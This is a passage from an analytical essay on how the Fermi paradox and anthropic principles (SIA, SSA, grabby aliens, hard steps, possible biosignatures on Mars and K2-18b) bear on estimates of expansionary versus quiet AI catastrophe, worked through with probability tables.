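Another objection is that multiplying uncertain fractions can skew the result. A fraction can't exceed 1 but can be arbitrarily close to 0, so each new doubt about a factor tends to extend the estimate's range downward. Learning that life might use some other chemistry should make life seem more likely, yet the added uncertainty could widen the range and make an empty galaxy seem more probable. This is a good reason not to treat 52 percent as a measurement, but it weakens the main argument less, because that argument requires only that very low values remain possible. To revive the paradox, someone would have to show that the origin of life and the steps after it can't be extremely improbable.

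One critic tried to set such a floor by limiting f<sub>l</sub> to between 0.01 and 1, on the grounds that life appeared early in Earth's history. With slightly more generous ranges for some other factors, this gave a 6 percent chance that we are alone in the galaxy and almost no chance that we are alone in the observable universe. The floor relied on a 2002 analysis by Lineweaver and Davis. According to Brewer and colleagues, later work found that much of that analysis's apparent strength came from a prior that already favored life starting easily.

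Other writers would extend the range much further down. The physicist Max Tegmark put a log-uniform prior on the average distance between civilizations. Only six orders of magnitude separate the radius of our galaxy from that of the observable universe, and the distance could be larger still, without limit. So if we learn that our galaxy is empty, the nearest civilization is probably too far away for us ever to see. Brian Lacki proposed a more restrained prior in *The Log Log Prior for the Frequency of Extraterrestrial Intelligences* (2016). It gives the range from one to ten orders of magnitude below 1 the same probability as the range from ten to a hundred orders below. This still allows extremely small chances for the origin of life, but they don't dominate merely because they span so many orders of magnitude.

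These disagreements strongly affect whether we should expect neighbors, but they have less effect on the probability of AI catastrophe. Suppose we take Lumina's milder assumptions as a guide and give a 20 percent prior to M = 0 and 80 percent to M = 10. In the equal-weights example, the silence lowers the probability of AI catastrophe from 40 percent to 39.1 percent. With the other critic's 6 percent for M = 0, the probability falls to 37.7 percent. If the alternative to an empty region is thousands of neighbors instead of ten, the change is even smaller.

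## Does our own existence favour a crowded universe?

So far we have used only the sky as evidence, but our own existence shows that at least one civilization reached our stage. If most galaxies never produce such a civilization, we were remarkably lucky, which might seem a reason to doubt that they are so rare. *Anthropic reasoning* deals with what we may infer from the fact that we exist and find ourselves where we do. It matters here because the silence is weak evidence about AI mainly when civilizations are rare.

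### Ten rooms or a thousand

*The Simulation Hypothesis Undercuts the SIA/Great Filter Doomsday Argument*, which Mark Xu wrote from interviews with the researcher Carl Shulman, includes a test case. God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads or a thousand if it lands tails. Each person wakes alone in a numbered room. You are one of them, and you haven't seen your number.

The *self-indication assumption* (SIA) weights each possible world by the number of observers in it who might be you. Tails has a hundred times as many as heads, so under SIA you should be 99 percent sure of tails. The *self-sampling assumption* (SSA) instead treats you as a random draw from the observers who actually exist in some chosen group, called the *reference class*. Somebody was going to wake up either way, so under SSA you should stay at 50 percent.

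Then you see that your number is between 1 and 10. Under SIA you now count only the people in the first ten rooms. Both worlds have ten of them, so you return to even odds. Under SSA, a number in that range was certain if the coin landed heads and had a 1 percent chance if it landed tails, so you should be 99 percent sure of heads.

| Probability of tails | Before seeing your number | After seeing a number from 1 to 10 |
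|---|---|---|
| SIA | 99% | 50% |
| SSA | 50% | 1% |

If we replace room numbers with birth order, the SSA row becomes the *doomsday argument*. According to this argument, our place in the birth order would be unusually early if trillions of humans were still to come but ordinary if the species ended soon, so we should consider an early end more likely than we otherwise would. Hanson had long rejected this argument by appealing to SIA. In *Very Bad News* (2010), he admitted that Katja Grace had found a different argument for doom that starts from SIA.

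### Why SIA puts the filter ahead

Grace compared three small worlds, each with three planets. The Great Filter comes before life in one world, before intelligence in another, and before space colonization in the third. One planet reaches our stage in each of the two worlds with an early filter, but all three do in the world with the late filter. If the worlds start out equally likely, SIA raises the probability of the late filter from a third to three fifths.

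With realistic numbers the shift is large. Xu and Shulman consider a case in which a star's chance of producing a civilization like ours, multiplied by that civilization's chance of expanding, must equal about one in ten billion. Suppose the chance of producing the civilization is equally likely to lie in any of the ten factors of ten between one in ten billion and 1. SIA makes each factor of ten about ten times as likely as the one below it, so the probability of the top one rises from 10 percent to 90 percent. We would then be 90 percent sure that at least a tenth of stars produce civilizations like ours and that almost none of those civilizations expand.

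Grace said that SIA could make us fairly confident in a large future filter even if we had initially put the chance that half the filter is ahead of us at only one in a billion. If half the filter is a factor of ten billion, moving it from the past to the future multiplies the number of civilizations at our stage by ten billion, which more than offsets the low prior.

This future filter can't consist of AI that expands, for the reason Grace gave in 2010. In an extract from her post, under *Anthropic principles agree on bigger future filters*, she concludes that AI is "less of a concern relative to other existential risks than otherwise estimated". Her reasoning doesn't cover quiet AI failure, which can be part of a future filter. SIA makes quiet failure more likely, along with the other candidates.

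It may seem odd that SIA defeats the ordinary doomsday argument but creates this one. Grace discusses this puzzle in *SIA and the two dimensional doomsday argument*. The two arguments differ in whether the timing of doom affects how many people share our position. If humanity is the only species considered, a later doom adds people after us but nobody at our stage, so SIA gives us no reason to expect an early end. With many planets and a filter of fixed total size, moving the filter later lets more planets reach our stage, so SIA favours a late filter.

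In an early objection, *SIA won't doom you* pointed out that every argument about the filter depends on time. If civilizations throughout the galaxy were all reaching our stage this century, none would have had time to expand, so the sky would be silent even if they all went on to settle the stars. SIA could then favor a crowded galaxy without implying anything bad about our future. The gloomy conclusion requires a reason to think that if there are many civilizations now, there were also many long ago.

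### Olson and Ord's model

Olson and Ord (2021), in *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations*, supply that timing. Their model has five steps.

First, they need a rate at which expanding civilizations appear. Let γ set the overall rate at which human-stage civilizations arise, per cubic billion light-years per billion years. A curve F(t), which follows the formation of Earth-like planets with a delay of several billion years for evolution, describes how that rate changes over cosmic time. A fraction q of the civilizations expand, so

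rate of new expansions at time t = γ × q × F(t).

Each expansion then grows as a sphere at a speed v, given as a fraction of the speed of light, and occupies every galaxy it reaches. If expansions start at random places, the fraction of space that is still unoccupied today is

e<sup>−γqv³s</sup>,

where s is about 1,268 and measures how much space and time in our past could have produced an expansion that would have reached us by now at the speed of light.

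The third step is the prior. Olson and Ord give γ a log-uniform prior over about 110 orders of magnitude. They leave the priors for q and v open because they want to know how *any* prior should change.

Then comes SIA. The number of civilizations in our position, at our date and in unoccupied space, is proportional to the rate at which civilizations arise times the fraction of space that is still free:

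γ × e<sup>−γqv³s</sup>.

The last step is to add up these numbers over all values of γ. Since a log-uniform prior is proportional to 1/γ, it cancels the γ in front, and the sum is 1/(qv³s). The prior P(q) therefore becomes

P(q)/q,

rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. In the same way, the prior for the speed becomes P(v)/v³.

A lower q leaves room for more civilizations like ours before expanding ones fill space. If expansion proceeds at half the speed of light, the unoccupied fraction of space drops sharply once γ passes about 0.013 when half of all civilizations expand (q = 0.5), but only once it passes about 6.3 when one in a thousand does (q = 0.001). The second case can hold 500 times as many civilizations that see an empty sky, so SIA favors it by a factor of 500. Someone who began with even odds between the two values would end up 99.8 percent sure of the lower one.

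With a wide log-uniform prior and no SIA, the silence favoured one of the same two values over the other by a factor of only about 1.13. The difference comes from the extra factor of γ, which leaves almost no weight on the nearly empty universes that are equally compatible with any q.

### How far a whole prior moves

The average q can fall by far less than the factor of 500 between two values of q. In the Dirichlet examples, dividing by q is equivalent to removing one imaginary case from the expansion outcomes. This lowers the average q from two out of five to one out of four under the equal-weights prior, and from four out of five to three out of four under the expansion-heavy prior.

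The table compares them with a log-uniform prior for q between one in 10,000 and 1. As with equal weights, we assume for this prior that half of all expansions are misaligned and a third of civilizations that don't expand suffer a quiet AI failure.

| Prior for q | Average q | Expansionary misaligned AI | All AI catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 40% → 25% | 20% → 12.5% | 40% → 37.5% |
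| Expansion-heavy | 80% → 75% | 60% → 56% | 64% → 61% |
| Log-uniform | 11% → 0.09% | 5% → 0.05% | 35% → 33% |

The log-uniform prior moves so much because it starts with a 25 percent probability that q is below one in 1,000, which SIA raises to about 90 percent. The expansion-heavy prior gives those values almost no probability, so SIA has little to multiply. Two people can therefore agree on SIA and on the number of stars and still disagree about whether q is 75 percent or less than a tenth of one percent. To agree, they would have to settle whether some obstacle could stop nearly everyone at our stage.

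In all three rows, the total risk from AI changes by only two or three percentage points. But with the log-uniform prior, nearly all of the remaining risk comes from quiet failure.

### Why searching the sky doesn't lower q again

Olson and Ord then suppose that astronomers survey the sky and find no expanding civilizations. We might expect this to lower q further, but they find that it has no effect. If the survey would detect a fraction f of the expansions whose light has reached us, the exponent in their formula changes from γqv³s to

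γqs[v³ + f(1 − v³)].

The part in square brackets doesn't contain q, so after adding up over γ we still get P(q)/q.

The fact that our region is unoccupied already limits how often expansions can start (γ times q). An empty survey tightens that limit by the same factor for every q. If expansions travel at half the speed of light, a perfect survey that finds nothing lowers the limit on γ eightfold, from 0.013 to about 0.0016 for q = 0.5, and from 6.3 to about 0.8 for q = 0.001. The lower q still allows 500 times as many civilizations. Finding some aliens wouldn't change the result for q either, because we would raise our estimate of γ by the same factor for every q.

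The survey does affect what we should believe about the speed of expansion. Olson and Ord imagine someone who thinks the practical speed limit is equally likely to be a tenth or nine tenths of the speed of light. Under SIA, that person should be about 99.9 percent sure of the lower limit, because slow expansions leave far more of space free. But slow expansions should also be visible long before they arrive. If a survey that would have caught half of them finds none, the probability of the lower limit drops to about 63 percent, and if a perfect survey finds none, it returns to 50 percent. Olson and Ord don't estimate what fraction of slow expansions existing surveys would have caught.

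In their model, only our own success in beginning to expand would undo the pessimism about q. The probability of that success is q, which exactly cancels the division by q. They note that it would come too late to guide us.

### Which dangers become more likely

Olson and Ord's update raises the probability of every independent cause of failure to expand, including extinction. If q is the product of q₁, q₂ and so on, the chances of getting past each challenge, then the prior for each chance changes just as the prior for q did. For example, P(q₁) becomes P(q₁)/q₁.

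The conclusion holds only for challenges that every civilization at our stage faces, such as a danger that comes with a technology they all discover. It does not make a weakness peculiar to human politics any more likely, because such a weakness could not have stopped other civilizations from filling the galaxy.

Olson and Ord don't apply this to AI, but expansionary misaligned AI is part of q, so it becomes less likely when q falls. Quiet AI failure, which prevents expansion, becomes more likely, as do plague and war. Someone who heard only that "existential risk goes up" could easily conclude that expansionary misaligned AI, the kind of AI catastrophe people most often discuss, also becomes more likely.

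### Ten neighbors again

We can now redo the example that gave even odds to ten neighbors and none. With equal weights on the five outcomes, the silence alone reduced the probability of the neighbors to about 6 percent. Under SIA we also count the civilizations in our position. The crowded region has eleven of them, including ours, and the empty one has only ours, so

probability of ten neighbors = (11 × 0.066) / (11 × 0.066 + 1) ≈ 42 percent.

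| | Silence alone | Silence and SIA |
|---|---|---|
| Ten neighbors exist | 6% | 42% |
| Expansionary misaligned AI | 19.2% | 14.4% |
| Quiet AI failure | 20.5% | 23.7% |
| All AI catastrophe | 39.7% | 38.1% |
| *Quiet share of AI catastrophe* | 52% | 62% |

The self-indication assumption (SIA), which favours hypotheses with more observers like us, roughly cancels the evidence that the silence provides against other civilisations. With those civilisations plausible again, the silence noticeably changes the relative likelihood of different kinds of AI failure, but it still barely changes the total risk.

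With the expansion-heavy weights, SIA raises the probability of ten neighbors from 0.1 percent to only 1.1 percent, so someone who is confident that AI expands can accept SIA and still conclude that we are alone.

A larger crowd doesn't always end up more probable under SIA. If we replace the ten neighbors with 1,000 and keep the equal weights, SIA multiplies the odds that they exist by 1,001, but the silence divides those odds by about 84,000, which leaves a probability of 1.2 percent. But with the log-uniform prior for q, silence from 1,000 neighbors has a probability of about 20 percent, and SIA raises the probability that they exist to 99.5 percent.

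### Loud aliens and our chance of joining them

Hanson and colleagues instead estimate the number of expanding civilizations from when humans appeared. They assume that evolution had to pass several *hard steps*, each of which would usually take much longer than a planet stays habitable. The chance of completing n such steps grows as the available time raised to the power n, so with six steps, doubling the time multiplies the chance by 64. Since small stars can shine for trillions of years, most advanced life should appear on their planets in the far future. According to the paper, more than 99 percent of it should appear after today, unless there are fewer than three hard steps and no planet stays habitable for more than 50 billion years.

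They explain our early date by proposing that loud civilizations are filling the universe and will leave no empty places where a species like ours could evolve later. Anyone who finds themselves in an empty region must therefore have appeared early. They estimate that loud civilizations already control 40 to 50 percent of the universe, and that our descendants could meet one in 200 million to two billion years. We don't see these civilizations, they argue, because their expansion is faster than half the speed of light.

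The paper uses R for the number of quiet civilizations per loud one. If loud civilizations grow out of quiet ones, each quiet civilization has a 1/R chance of becoming loud. This chance is the same quantity as q, and it applies to us too. One of the paper's authors asked his Twitter followers about humanity's prospects, and their median answer corresponded to an R of about 2.5, or a 40 percent chance.

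Anyone who accepts that figure should expect a very empty galaxy. We should expect even one other civilization in the galaxy's history only if R is above 10,000. The expected number is proportional to R, so an R of 2.5 gives about one chance in 4,000 that there has been another. To expect one that is active now, we would need an R above ten million, even if quiet civilizations last a million years. We can therefore expect to hear from neighbors only if civilizations like ours almost never expand.

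Our early date helps us estimate how often loud civilizations appear, but not how many quiet ones there are for each loud one, a ratio called R. Hanson and colleagues note that SIA favors higher values of R in proportion to R, which matches Olson and Ord's division by q. SIA therefore favors an R of 10,000 over the Twitter median by a factor of 4,000.

The model doesn't distinguish between loud civilizations run by their own people and those run by an AI that replaced them. A high R therefore suggests that both are less likely, which is bad news for human expansion but good news about expansionary AI. The model also covers only expansions that visibly change the space they occupy. Ivliev accepts the model's limits on how common capable civilizations can be, but argues that it doesn't rule out machines that spread quietly.

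### The same aliens under different rules

In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model* ("grabby" means loud), Tristan Cook tested how much these results depend on the anthropic rule. He put priors on the number of hard steps, their difficulty, the number of habitable planets, and how long planets stay habitable, then updated on when we appeared and the absence of visible expansions. Under SIA, we should be almost certain that many loud civilizations will appear in the part of the universe our descendants could affect, but under SSA, we should be about 85 percent confident that none will.

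His SSA result contradicts Hanson and colleagues, who he says used SSA implicitly. The answer depends largely on whether planets around long-lived stars can support advanced life. If they certainly can, humans are very early and SSA also favors loud aliens. If they can't, humans aren't especially early, so there is little to explain. Hanson defended his team's analysis in *Cook's Critique of Our Earliness Argument*.

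Of a million simulated worlds, the one that best fits our observations under either rule has about 7,000 loud civilizations in each volume the size of the observable universe. They control 22 percent of space, and only 2.5 percent of human-stage civilizations become loud. Those are poor odds for our own expansion, but far better than one in 10,000. The 2.5 percent figure comes from that one world, not from an average over all the simulated worlds.

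Some researchers prefer to avoid anthropic probabilities. They use *anthropic decision theory* to work out which choice would be best, given that everyone in a position like ours who reasons as we do will make the same choice. Lukas Finnveden used both this approach and SIA in *Quantifying anthropic effects on the Fermi paradox* (2019). He found that others would eventually reach about 70 percent of the space that humanity might settle anyway, and that most decision theories of this kind have the same practical implications as SIA. According to Cook, whether they agree with SIA depends on one's ethics. Someone who wants the greatest total welfare should act much as if SIA were true, while someone who wants the highest average welfare should act much as if SSA were true.

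But the most likely world may not be the one that matters most for our decisions. Cook also describes the world that someone who cares about total welfare should bet on, if the value at stake is proportional to the resources our descendants could control. In that world, about 90 percent of human-stage civilizations become loud. As with the cancellation in Olson and Ord's model, this is because worlds with a low q contain more civilizations like ours, but each has less chance of affecting anything beyond its own planet.

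SIA is of limited use to someone deciding whether to work on AI safety. It may lower the probability of expansionary misaligned AI, but it also lowers the probability of a good expansion, and the outcome of building AI has the largest effects in worlds where expansion is possible.

### The presumptuous philosopher

SIA can make us extremely confident about the physical world without any experiment. In a thought experiment by Bostrom, physicists have narrowed the theory of everything to two candidates. The evidence supports them equally, but one implies a trillion times as many observers as the other. The physicists plan a simple experiment to decide between them, but a philosopher who accepts SIA tells them the experiment is unnecessary, because the theory with more observers is already a trillion times as likely to be true.

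Most people find this absurd, yet the argument for a late filter has the same form. *Presumptuous Philosopher Proves Panspermia* applies the same reasoning to the idea that life can travel between stars, perhaps inside rocks. If it can, there might be a billion times as many civilizations, so under SIA we should be nearly certain that it can. Life could then be common in our galaxy even if it almost never begins, which would undermine the easiest explanation of the silence.

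Rejecting SIA in favor of SSA also has a problem, because SSA leads to the doomsday argument. We might instead divide our confidence between the two rules. Giving equal weight to the two columns of the ten-neighbor table would put the probability of the crowded region at about 24 percent and the quiet share of AI catastrophe at about 57 percent.

SIA also doesn't favor crowded universes as such. A commenter on Finnveden's post compared a theory on which only the Earth has life, and was certain to have it, with one on which every planet has a 50 percent chance of life. SIA favors the first theory two to one, because it guarantees that someone exists in exactly our situation. Theories so finely tuned to the Earth are implausible from the start, but SIA doesn't count against them.

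In an infinite universe, there are infinitely many civilizations even if they are extremely rare, so simply counting observers gives no reason to prefer a crowded universe. Olson and Ord avoid this problem by counting observers per unit of volume. Someone who doesn't count this way can accept SIA without accepting P(q)/q.

### Who belongs in the reference class?

SSA requires choosing a reference class, which SIA mostly avoids. According to *Anthropic principles agree on bigger future filters*, SSA makes a large future filter more likely only if the reference class includes people who have passed it. If the class contains only civilizations at our stage, their number doesn't affect the result. The probability of ten neighbors is then 6 percent, the same as from the silence alone.

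If the class also includes our descendants, we have to decide whether a misaligned AI counts among them. Suppose we are alone, the five outcomes are equally likely, and expansion by members of the class would produce a thousand times as many members as lived before it. If only humans count, our early position is strong evidence against human expansion but not against expansion by a misaligned AI, because the AI adds nobody to the class. The probability of human expansion falls almost to zero and that of each of the other four outcomes rises to 25 percent, so the probability of AI catastrophe rises from 40 to 50 percent.

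If we could also have been one of the AI's machines, both kinds of expansion become very unlikely. The three quiet outcomes rise to 33 percent each, and AI catastrophe falls to 33 percent. So under SSA, the risk from AI can go up or down depending on whether we count the machines.

### If most observers like us are simulated

Xu and Shulman's objection accepts SIA but applies it to simulated people too. An intergalactic civilization could run computer simulations of early civilizations, and the people inside might have experiences just like ours. *The Simulation Hypothesis Undercuts the SIA/Great Filter Doomsday Argument* supposes that such a civilization would produce a trillion times as many people with experiences like ours per galaxy as there would be in a universe full of young civilizations that never expand. SIA then favors expansion with simulations over the late filter by a trillion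 to one.

For that many simulations to exist, some civilization must expand. SIA therefore favors a universe in which expansions are common enough to claim nearly all the resources within reach, which requires only about one successful civilization in each region that could be settled. As long as that happens, the number of simulations depends little on q. Xu and Shulman conclude that if we accept SIA, we should be convinced that we are simulated and have no strong views about late filters in the outside world. They don't endorse SIA and prefer something close to anthropic decision theory.

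Anyone who relies on SIA to argue for a late filter will find this objection hard to escape. We can't dismiss simulations as too speculative, because even a one in a million chance that they are possible would still leave odds of a million to one that we live in one. If we do, our empty sky would not be much evidence about real civilizations, since whoever ran the simulation would have chosen what we see.

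The original argument applies again, however, if we assume that we are not simulated. We then leave simulated people out of the count, and SIA favors universes with many real civilizations at our stage and a low q. The possibility that we are not simulated may deserve most of our attention even if it is unlikely, because we could affect far more of the future from a real planet than from a simulated one. A simulated humanity would probably never reach the stars, since simulating a whole galaxy of settlers would take far more computation than simulating one planet.

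## What discoveries would strengthen or weaken the inference?

The silence changes the mix of failure modes noticeably if M is large and hardly at all if M is close to zero. Evidence about the size of M comes mostly from biology and astronomy. M is roughly the number of suitable planets within range, multiplied by r, the chance that such a planet produces simple life, and by s, the chance that simple life leads to a human-stage civilization. A discovery that raises our estimate of r or s makes the silence more informative about AI, and one that lowers either makes it less so.

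It is easier to show that life is common than that it is rare. If astronomers examined 100 suitable planets and found nothing, they could be fairly confident that r is below 3 percent, but that would still allow up to 300 million planets with life among ten billion. If they found life on one of the first few planets, an r of one in a trillion would become very hard to believe.

### Would finding life be bad news?

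Hanson and Bostrom thought that finding life elsewhere would suggest that the hard part of the filter is still ahead of us. Verendel and Häggström tested this argument by choosing a prior for three probabilities: that a planet develops simple life (r), that simple life leads to a human-stage civilization (s), and that such a civilization becomes visible to us (q). They then multiplied the prior by the probability of each observation, which is (1 − rsq)<sup>N</sup> for silence from N planets, r for finding simple life on one planet, and rs for finding a human-stage civilization there.

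Multiplying by r favors large values of r, but the silence still requires the product rsq to be tiny, so s or q is probably smaller than we thought. Finding life therefore lowers the expected value of q if the three probabilities are independent, whether each has a uniform prior or a log-uniform one between 10<sup>−100</sup> and 1. But finding life raises the expected value of q under another prior that Verendel and Häggström tried, a log-uniform one in which r, s, and q are always equal.

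The table applies these priors to 10<sup>22</sup> planets, their rough figure for the observable universe. The last row, which makes r and s equal but leaves q independent, is not one of their priors.

| Prior | Average q after silence | After also finding simple life | After also finding a civilization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, uniform | 0.038 | 0.020 | 10<sup>−19</sup> |
| Independent, log-uniform | 0.0042 | 0.0035 | 10<sup>−21</sup> |
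| Perfectly correlated, log-uniform | 2 × 10<sup>−10</sup> | 2 × 10<sup>−8</sup> | 3 × 10<sup>−8</sup> |
| Only r and s correlated, log-uniform | 0.0039 | 10<sup>−13</sup> | 3 × 10<sup>−23</sup> |

With the independent priors, finding simple life would make only a modest difference to the inference, because a small s could still explain the silence. Finding a civilization would rule out that explanation and leave only q.

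The perfectly correlated prior makes r, s, and q equal. Their product can't be much above 10<sup>−22</sup>, so none of them can be much above one in 20 million. Finding life raises the average q about a hundredfold, but only to one in 40 million. Expansionary misaligned AI is part of q, so it would also become more likely, but it would still hardly be worth worrying about.

Verendel and Häggström offer a possible physical interpretation of the correlation, in which some universes are "generally amenable to producing complexity" while others are generally sterile. They compare this with cellular automata, simple programs that update a grid of cells by fixed rules. Some rules produce endlessly intricate patterns, while others soon produce nothing of interest. If our universe were of the first kind, the same laws would make it easier for chemistry to produce life, for life to produce minds,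 and for minds to produce a civilization that spreads.

They consider perfect correlation too extreme, but show that finding life can still raise the expected q if we mix in a small share of the independent uniform prior. A link between r and s is more plausible than a link between either and q. A planet with a stable climate for billions of years would help life begin and become complex, but it wouldn't make starships easier to build or AI easier to control. If only r and s are linked, finding microbes would be much worse news for expansion than under fully independent priors, because it would suggest that intelligence is common too.

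The model also treats a discovery as the result of checking one randomly chosen planet. If astronomers found life only after checking 10,000 planets, the discovery would suggest an r of around one in 10,000, and q would fall by less.

### How quickly life began on Earth

Life appeared early in Earth's history, but this may be weaker evidence that life starts easily than it seems. If intelligence usually takes about four billion years to evolve, and a planet like Earth stays habitable for little more than five billion, then observers can arise only where life happened to begin early. They would all see an early start on their own planet, even if life almost never begins. The astronomer David Kipping has tried to measure how strong the evidence is given this selection effect.

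In his calculation, the odds in favor of a fast origin of life over a slow one are at least

T / (2t),

where T is the time for which Earth supports life and t is the time that passed before the earliest evidence of life. The formula holds as long as T is at least 2t plus the time from that evidence to the arrival of intelligence. Kipping (2025), in *Strong Evidence That Abiogenesis Is a Rapid Process on Earth Analogs*, takes T to be 5.3 billion years. Fossils from 3.7 billion years ago make t about 0.7 billion years and give odds of nearly 4 to 1. Carbon isotopes from 4.1 billion years ago give about 9 to 1. A recent genetic study dates the last common ancestor of all living things to 4.2 billion years ago, which raises the odds to 13 to 1.

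The odds stay at 10 to 1 or better however long the biosphere lasts, and even if an unknown civilization arose on Earth 535 million years ago. But Kipping warns that the date of the common ancestor may turn out to be wrong. Conditions like Earth's could also be extremely rare, in which case life could begin quickly here and still be rare elsewhere.

Brewer and colleagues reach a more cautious conclusion: the early start "does not rule out pessimistic possibilities". They discuss a formula for the probability of the observed date, given the rate λ at which life begins:

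λe<sup>−λt</sup> / (1 − e<sup>−λA</sup>),

where A is the present age of the Earth. If life began after 0.5 billion years and A is 4.5 billion, the best-fitting rate makes that date only about 3.3 times as probable as a rate close to zero does. All very slow rates do equally well, because once we know that life began at some point before us, a rate of one origin per trillion years and a rate of one per 10<sup>50</sup> years both make every date equally likely.

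Kipping's result is therefore compatible with this one. The early start counts against every slow rate by the same modest factor. Sandberg and colleagues had given a 41 percent probability to life beginning on fewer than one in 100 billion planets. If Earth's conditions are typical, a factor of 13 against slow rates would reduce that to between 5 and 6 percent. That is a large change, but under the equal-weights prior, if the alternative is a region with ten neighbors, the silence would bring the odds of an empty region back to nearly even. Kipping's argument is also only about r, so s could still be small enough to leave us without neighbors.

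### Did intelligence need a run of luck?

The best-known argument for a small s comes from the physicist Brandon Carter, who noticed in 1983 that humans appeared roughly halfway through the sun's life. The time intelligence usually takes to evolve should have no connection with the lifetime of a star, so it would be a strange coincidence if the two were similar. If intelligence usually evolved quickly, we should have appeared much earlier, and Carter could see no reason for a delay. He concluded that it usually takes far longer than a star lasts, so only rare, lucky planets produce it in time. Life on these planets has to get through one or more hard steps.

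Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024), in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, suggest that there may be no hard steps, and that humans arrived late because evolution had to wait for the environment to change. Humans need at least 53 to 59 percent of today's oxygen level to live somewhere permanently. The atmosphere has reliably held that much for only about the last 9 percent of Earth's history.

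They examine five popular candidates for hard steps: the origin of life, photosynthesis that releases oxygen, complex cells, animals, and humans. Each seems to have happened only once, which makes it look improbable. But there are other ways to explain why something seems to have happened once:

- Later examples may have died out without a trace. An amoeba called *Paulinella* acquired its own photosynthetic structures within the last 140 million years, separately from the ancestors of plants. It has only three known photosynthetic species. If the same thing had happened a billion years ago and those species had died out, paleontologists would probably never know.
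- The first species to make a change may have taken over the available habitats and left no room for a second.
- The change may have destroyed the conditions that made it possible. Oxygen from photosynthesis, for example, removed the kind of atmosphere in which life began.

This bears on intelligence as well as life, and it could change M enormously. Suppose ten billion suitable planets are within range. If a planet has a 1 percent chance of completing each of the five steps in time, we should expect one civilization. If the chance is 50 percent for each step, we should expect about 300 million.

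Mills and colleagues don't claim to have disproved the hard-steps model. Their alternative doesn't depend on biological luck, but it does require a planet that can build up oxygen before becoming uninhabitable. They accept that if this is unlikely, hard steps would still exist but would be geological. Their argument therefore weakens one reason for believing that s is small, but it doesn't show that s is large.

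They also say, wrongly, that the Great Filter depends on the hard-steps model. If none of the past steps is hard, the silence still needs an explanation, and more of the filter has to lie ahead. The argument that loud aliens are filling the universe does depend on hard steps, because it starts from the claim that humans are surprisingly early.

Astronomers could test the proposal by studying the atmospheres of many Earth-like planets. If there are no hard steps, oxygen-rich atmospheres and signs of technology should both be common among the older planets. If photosynthesis is a hard step but the origin of life is not, astronomers should find many planets with life and almost none with oxygen.

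### Two possible signs of life

In July 2024, NASA's Perseverance rover drilled a sample from Cheyava Falls, a Martian rock covered in pale spots with dark rims. On Earth, microbes can produce similar spots in sediment. According to Exame's *Nasa encontra possível pista de vida em Marte* (2026), scientists call the Martian spots a potential biosignature because chemistry without life might also produce them, and the rover's instruments can't determine which explanation is right.

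Later work on the rock has not settled the question. A team using one of the rover's instruments found large, tangled carbon molecules in it. Geo News' *Nasa rover takes a closer look at organic carbon on Mars* (2026) quotes Kyle Uckert, who co-led the study, as saying the result does not "push the needle any further towards biotic or abiotic origins". He wants the sample brought to Earth, but in January 2026 Congress effectively cancelled the mission to fetch it, as Tech Times' *Curiosity Rover Detects More Than 20 Organic Molecules in 3.5-Billion-Year-Old Martian Rock* (2026) reports. China plans to launch a mission in 2028 that would bring back different Martian samples around 2031, according to Таралеж's *НАСА може би има доказателства, че някога е съществувал живот*, a Bulgarian account of reporting by CNN.

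At present, then, Cheyava Falls should hardly change our estimate of M. Even definite fossils might not change it much, because life could have traveled between Mars and Earth inside rocks. If Martian microbes shared our biochemistry, they might have the same origin as life on Earth.

Life on K2-18b, a planet orbiting another star, would almost certainly have an independent origin. The planet is about 2.6 times as wide as Earth and has an atmosphere rich in hydrogen, perhaps with an ocean beneath it. *New Constraints on DMS and DMDS in the Atmosphere of K2-18 b* (Madhusudhan, Constantinou and colleagues, 2025) reported signs of dimethyl sulfide (DMS) or a related molecule in observations from the James Webb Space Telescope. On Earth, marine plankton produce DMS.

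The claim has not held up well. The original evidence corresponds to a Bayes factor of about 20 in favor of a model with these molecules over one without them. *Three outstanding physical questions for K2-18 b and other temperate sub-Neptunes* (2026) describes one analysis that found a factor of only 1.3 for DMS and another in which simple hydrocarbons such as propyne fit better. *Insufficient evidence for DMS and DMDS in the atmosphere of K2-18 b* (2025) draws its conclusion from a joint reanalysis of all the Webb observations. *K2-18b Does Not Meet The Standards of Evidence For Life* (2025) also finds that claims to have detected gases made by life are not yet robust.

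*A Homogeneous Survey of JWST MIRI Transmission Spectra of 10 Exoplanets* (Binet, Madhusudhan and colleagues, 2026) found hints of complex molecules on K2-18b and two similar planets but not on the other seven. The group, which also made the original claim, thinks the signals are probably real because a fault in the instrument should have affected all ten planets. It still can't identify the molecules or say whether life produced them.

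If astronomers found life on K2-18b, r would have to be fairly high, because they have examined very few planets of this kind. We would learn less about s. Mills and colleagues note that an open fire needs nearly 90 percent of today's oxygen level, so creatures on an ocean planet with a hydrogen atmosphere could not smelt metal as our ancestors did. If most life is on such planets, the galaxy might contain a great deal of life but hardly any civilizations.

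### Four discoveries and their effect on the mix

We can estimate the effect of larger discoveries with the earlier example, which gave the five outcomes equal weights and started with even odds between ten neighbors and none. Suppose we would be ten times as likely to find independent microbes if the neighbors existed, and that finding any other civilization, alive or dead, would make us certain that all ten existed.

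| Discovery | Expansionary misaligned AI | Quiet AI failure | Non-AI catastrophe | All AI catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, only silence | 19.2% | 20.5% | 20.5% | 39.7% |
| Independent microbial life | 14.7% | 23.5% | 23.5% | 38.2% |
| A living radio civilization | 6.7% | 28.9% | 28.9% | 35.6% |
| Ruins, cause unknown | 6.7% | 32.5% | 32.5% | 39.2% |
| Ruins, destroyed by AI | 6.7% | 43.3% | 21.7% | 50.0% |
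| Ruins, destroyed by war | 6.7% | 21.7% | 43.3% | 28.3% |
| A galaxy visibly taken over | 10.0% | 26.7% | 26.7% | 36.7% |

Finding **microbial life that arose independently of life on Earth** would raise the probability of ten neighbors from 6 percent to 40 percent. Expansionary misaligned AI would become less likely, but the total risk from AI would barely change. The effect would be smaller if we already expected life to be common and thought intelligence was the rare step.

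**A living radio civilization** would be much stronger evidence, because it would show that both life and intelligence can arise nearby. There would probably be far more than ten others. If there were 1,000, the probability of expansionary misaligned AI would fall to 0.1 percent. Someone with the expansion-heavy prior would lower the total probability of AI catastrophe from 64 percent to 20 percent.

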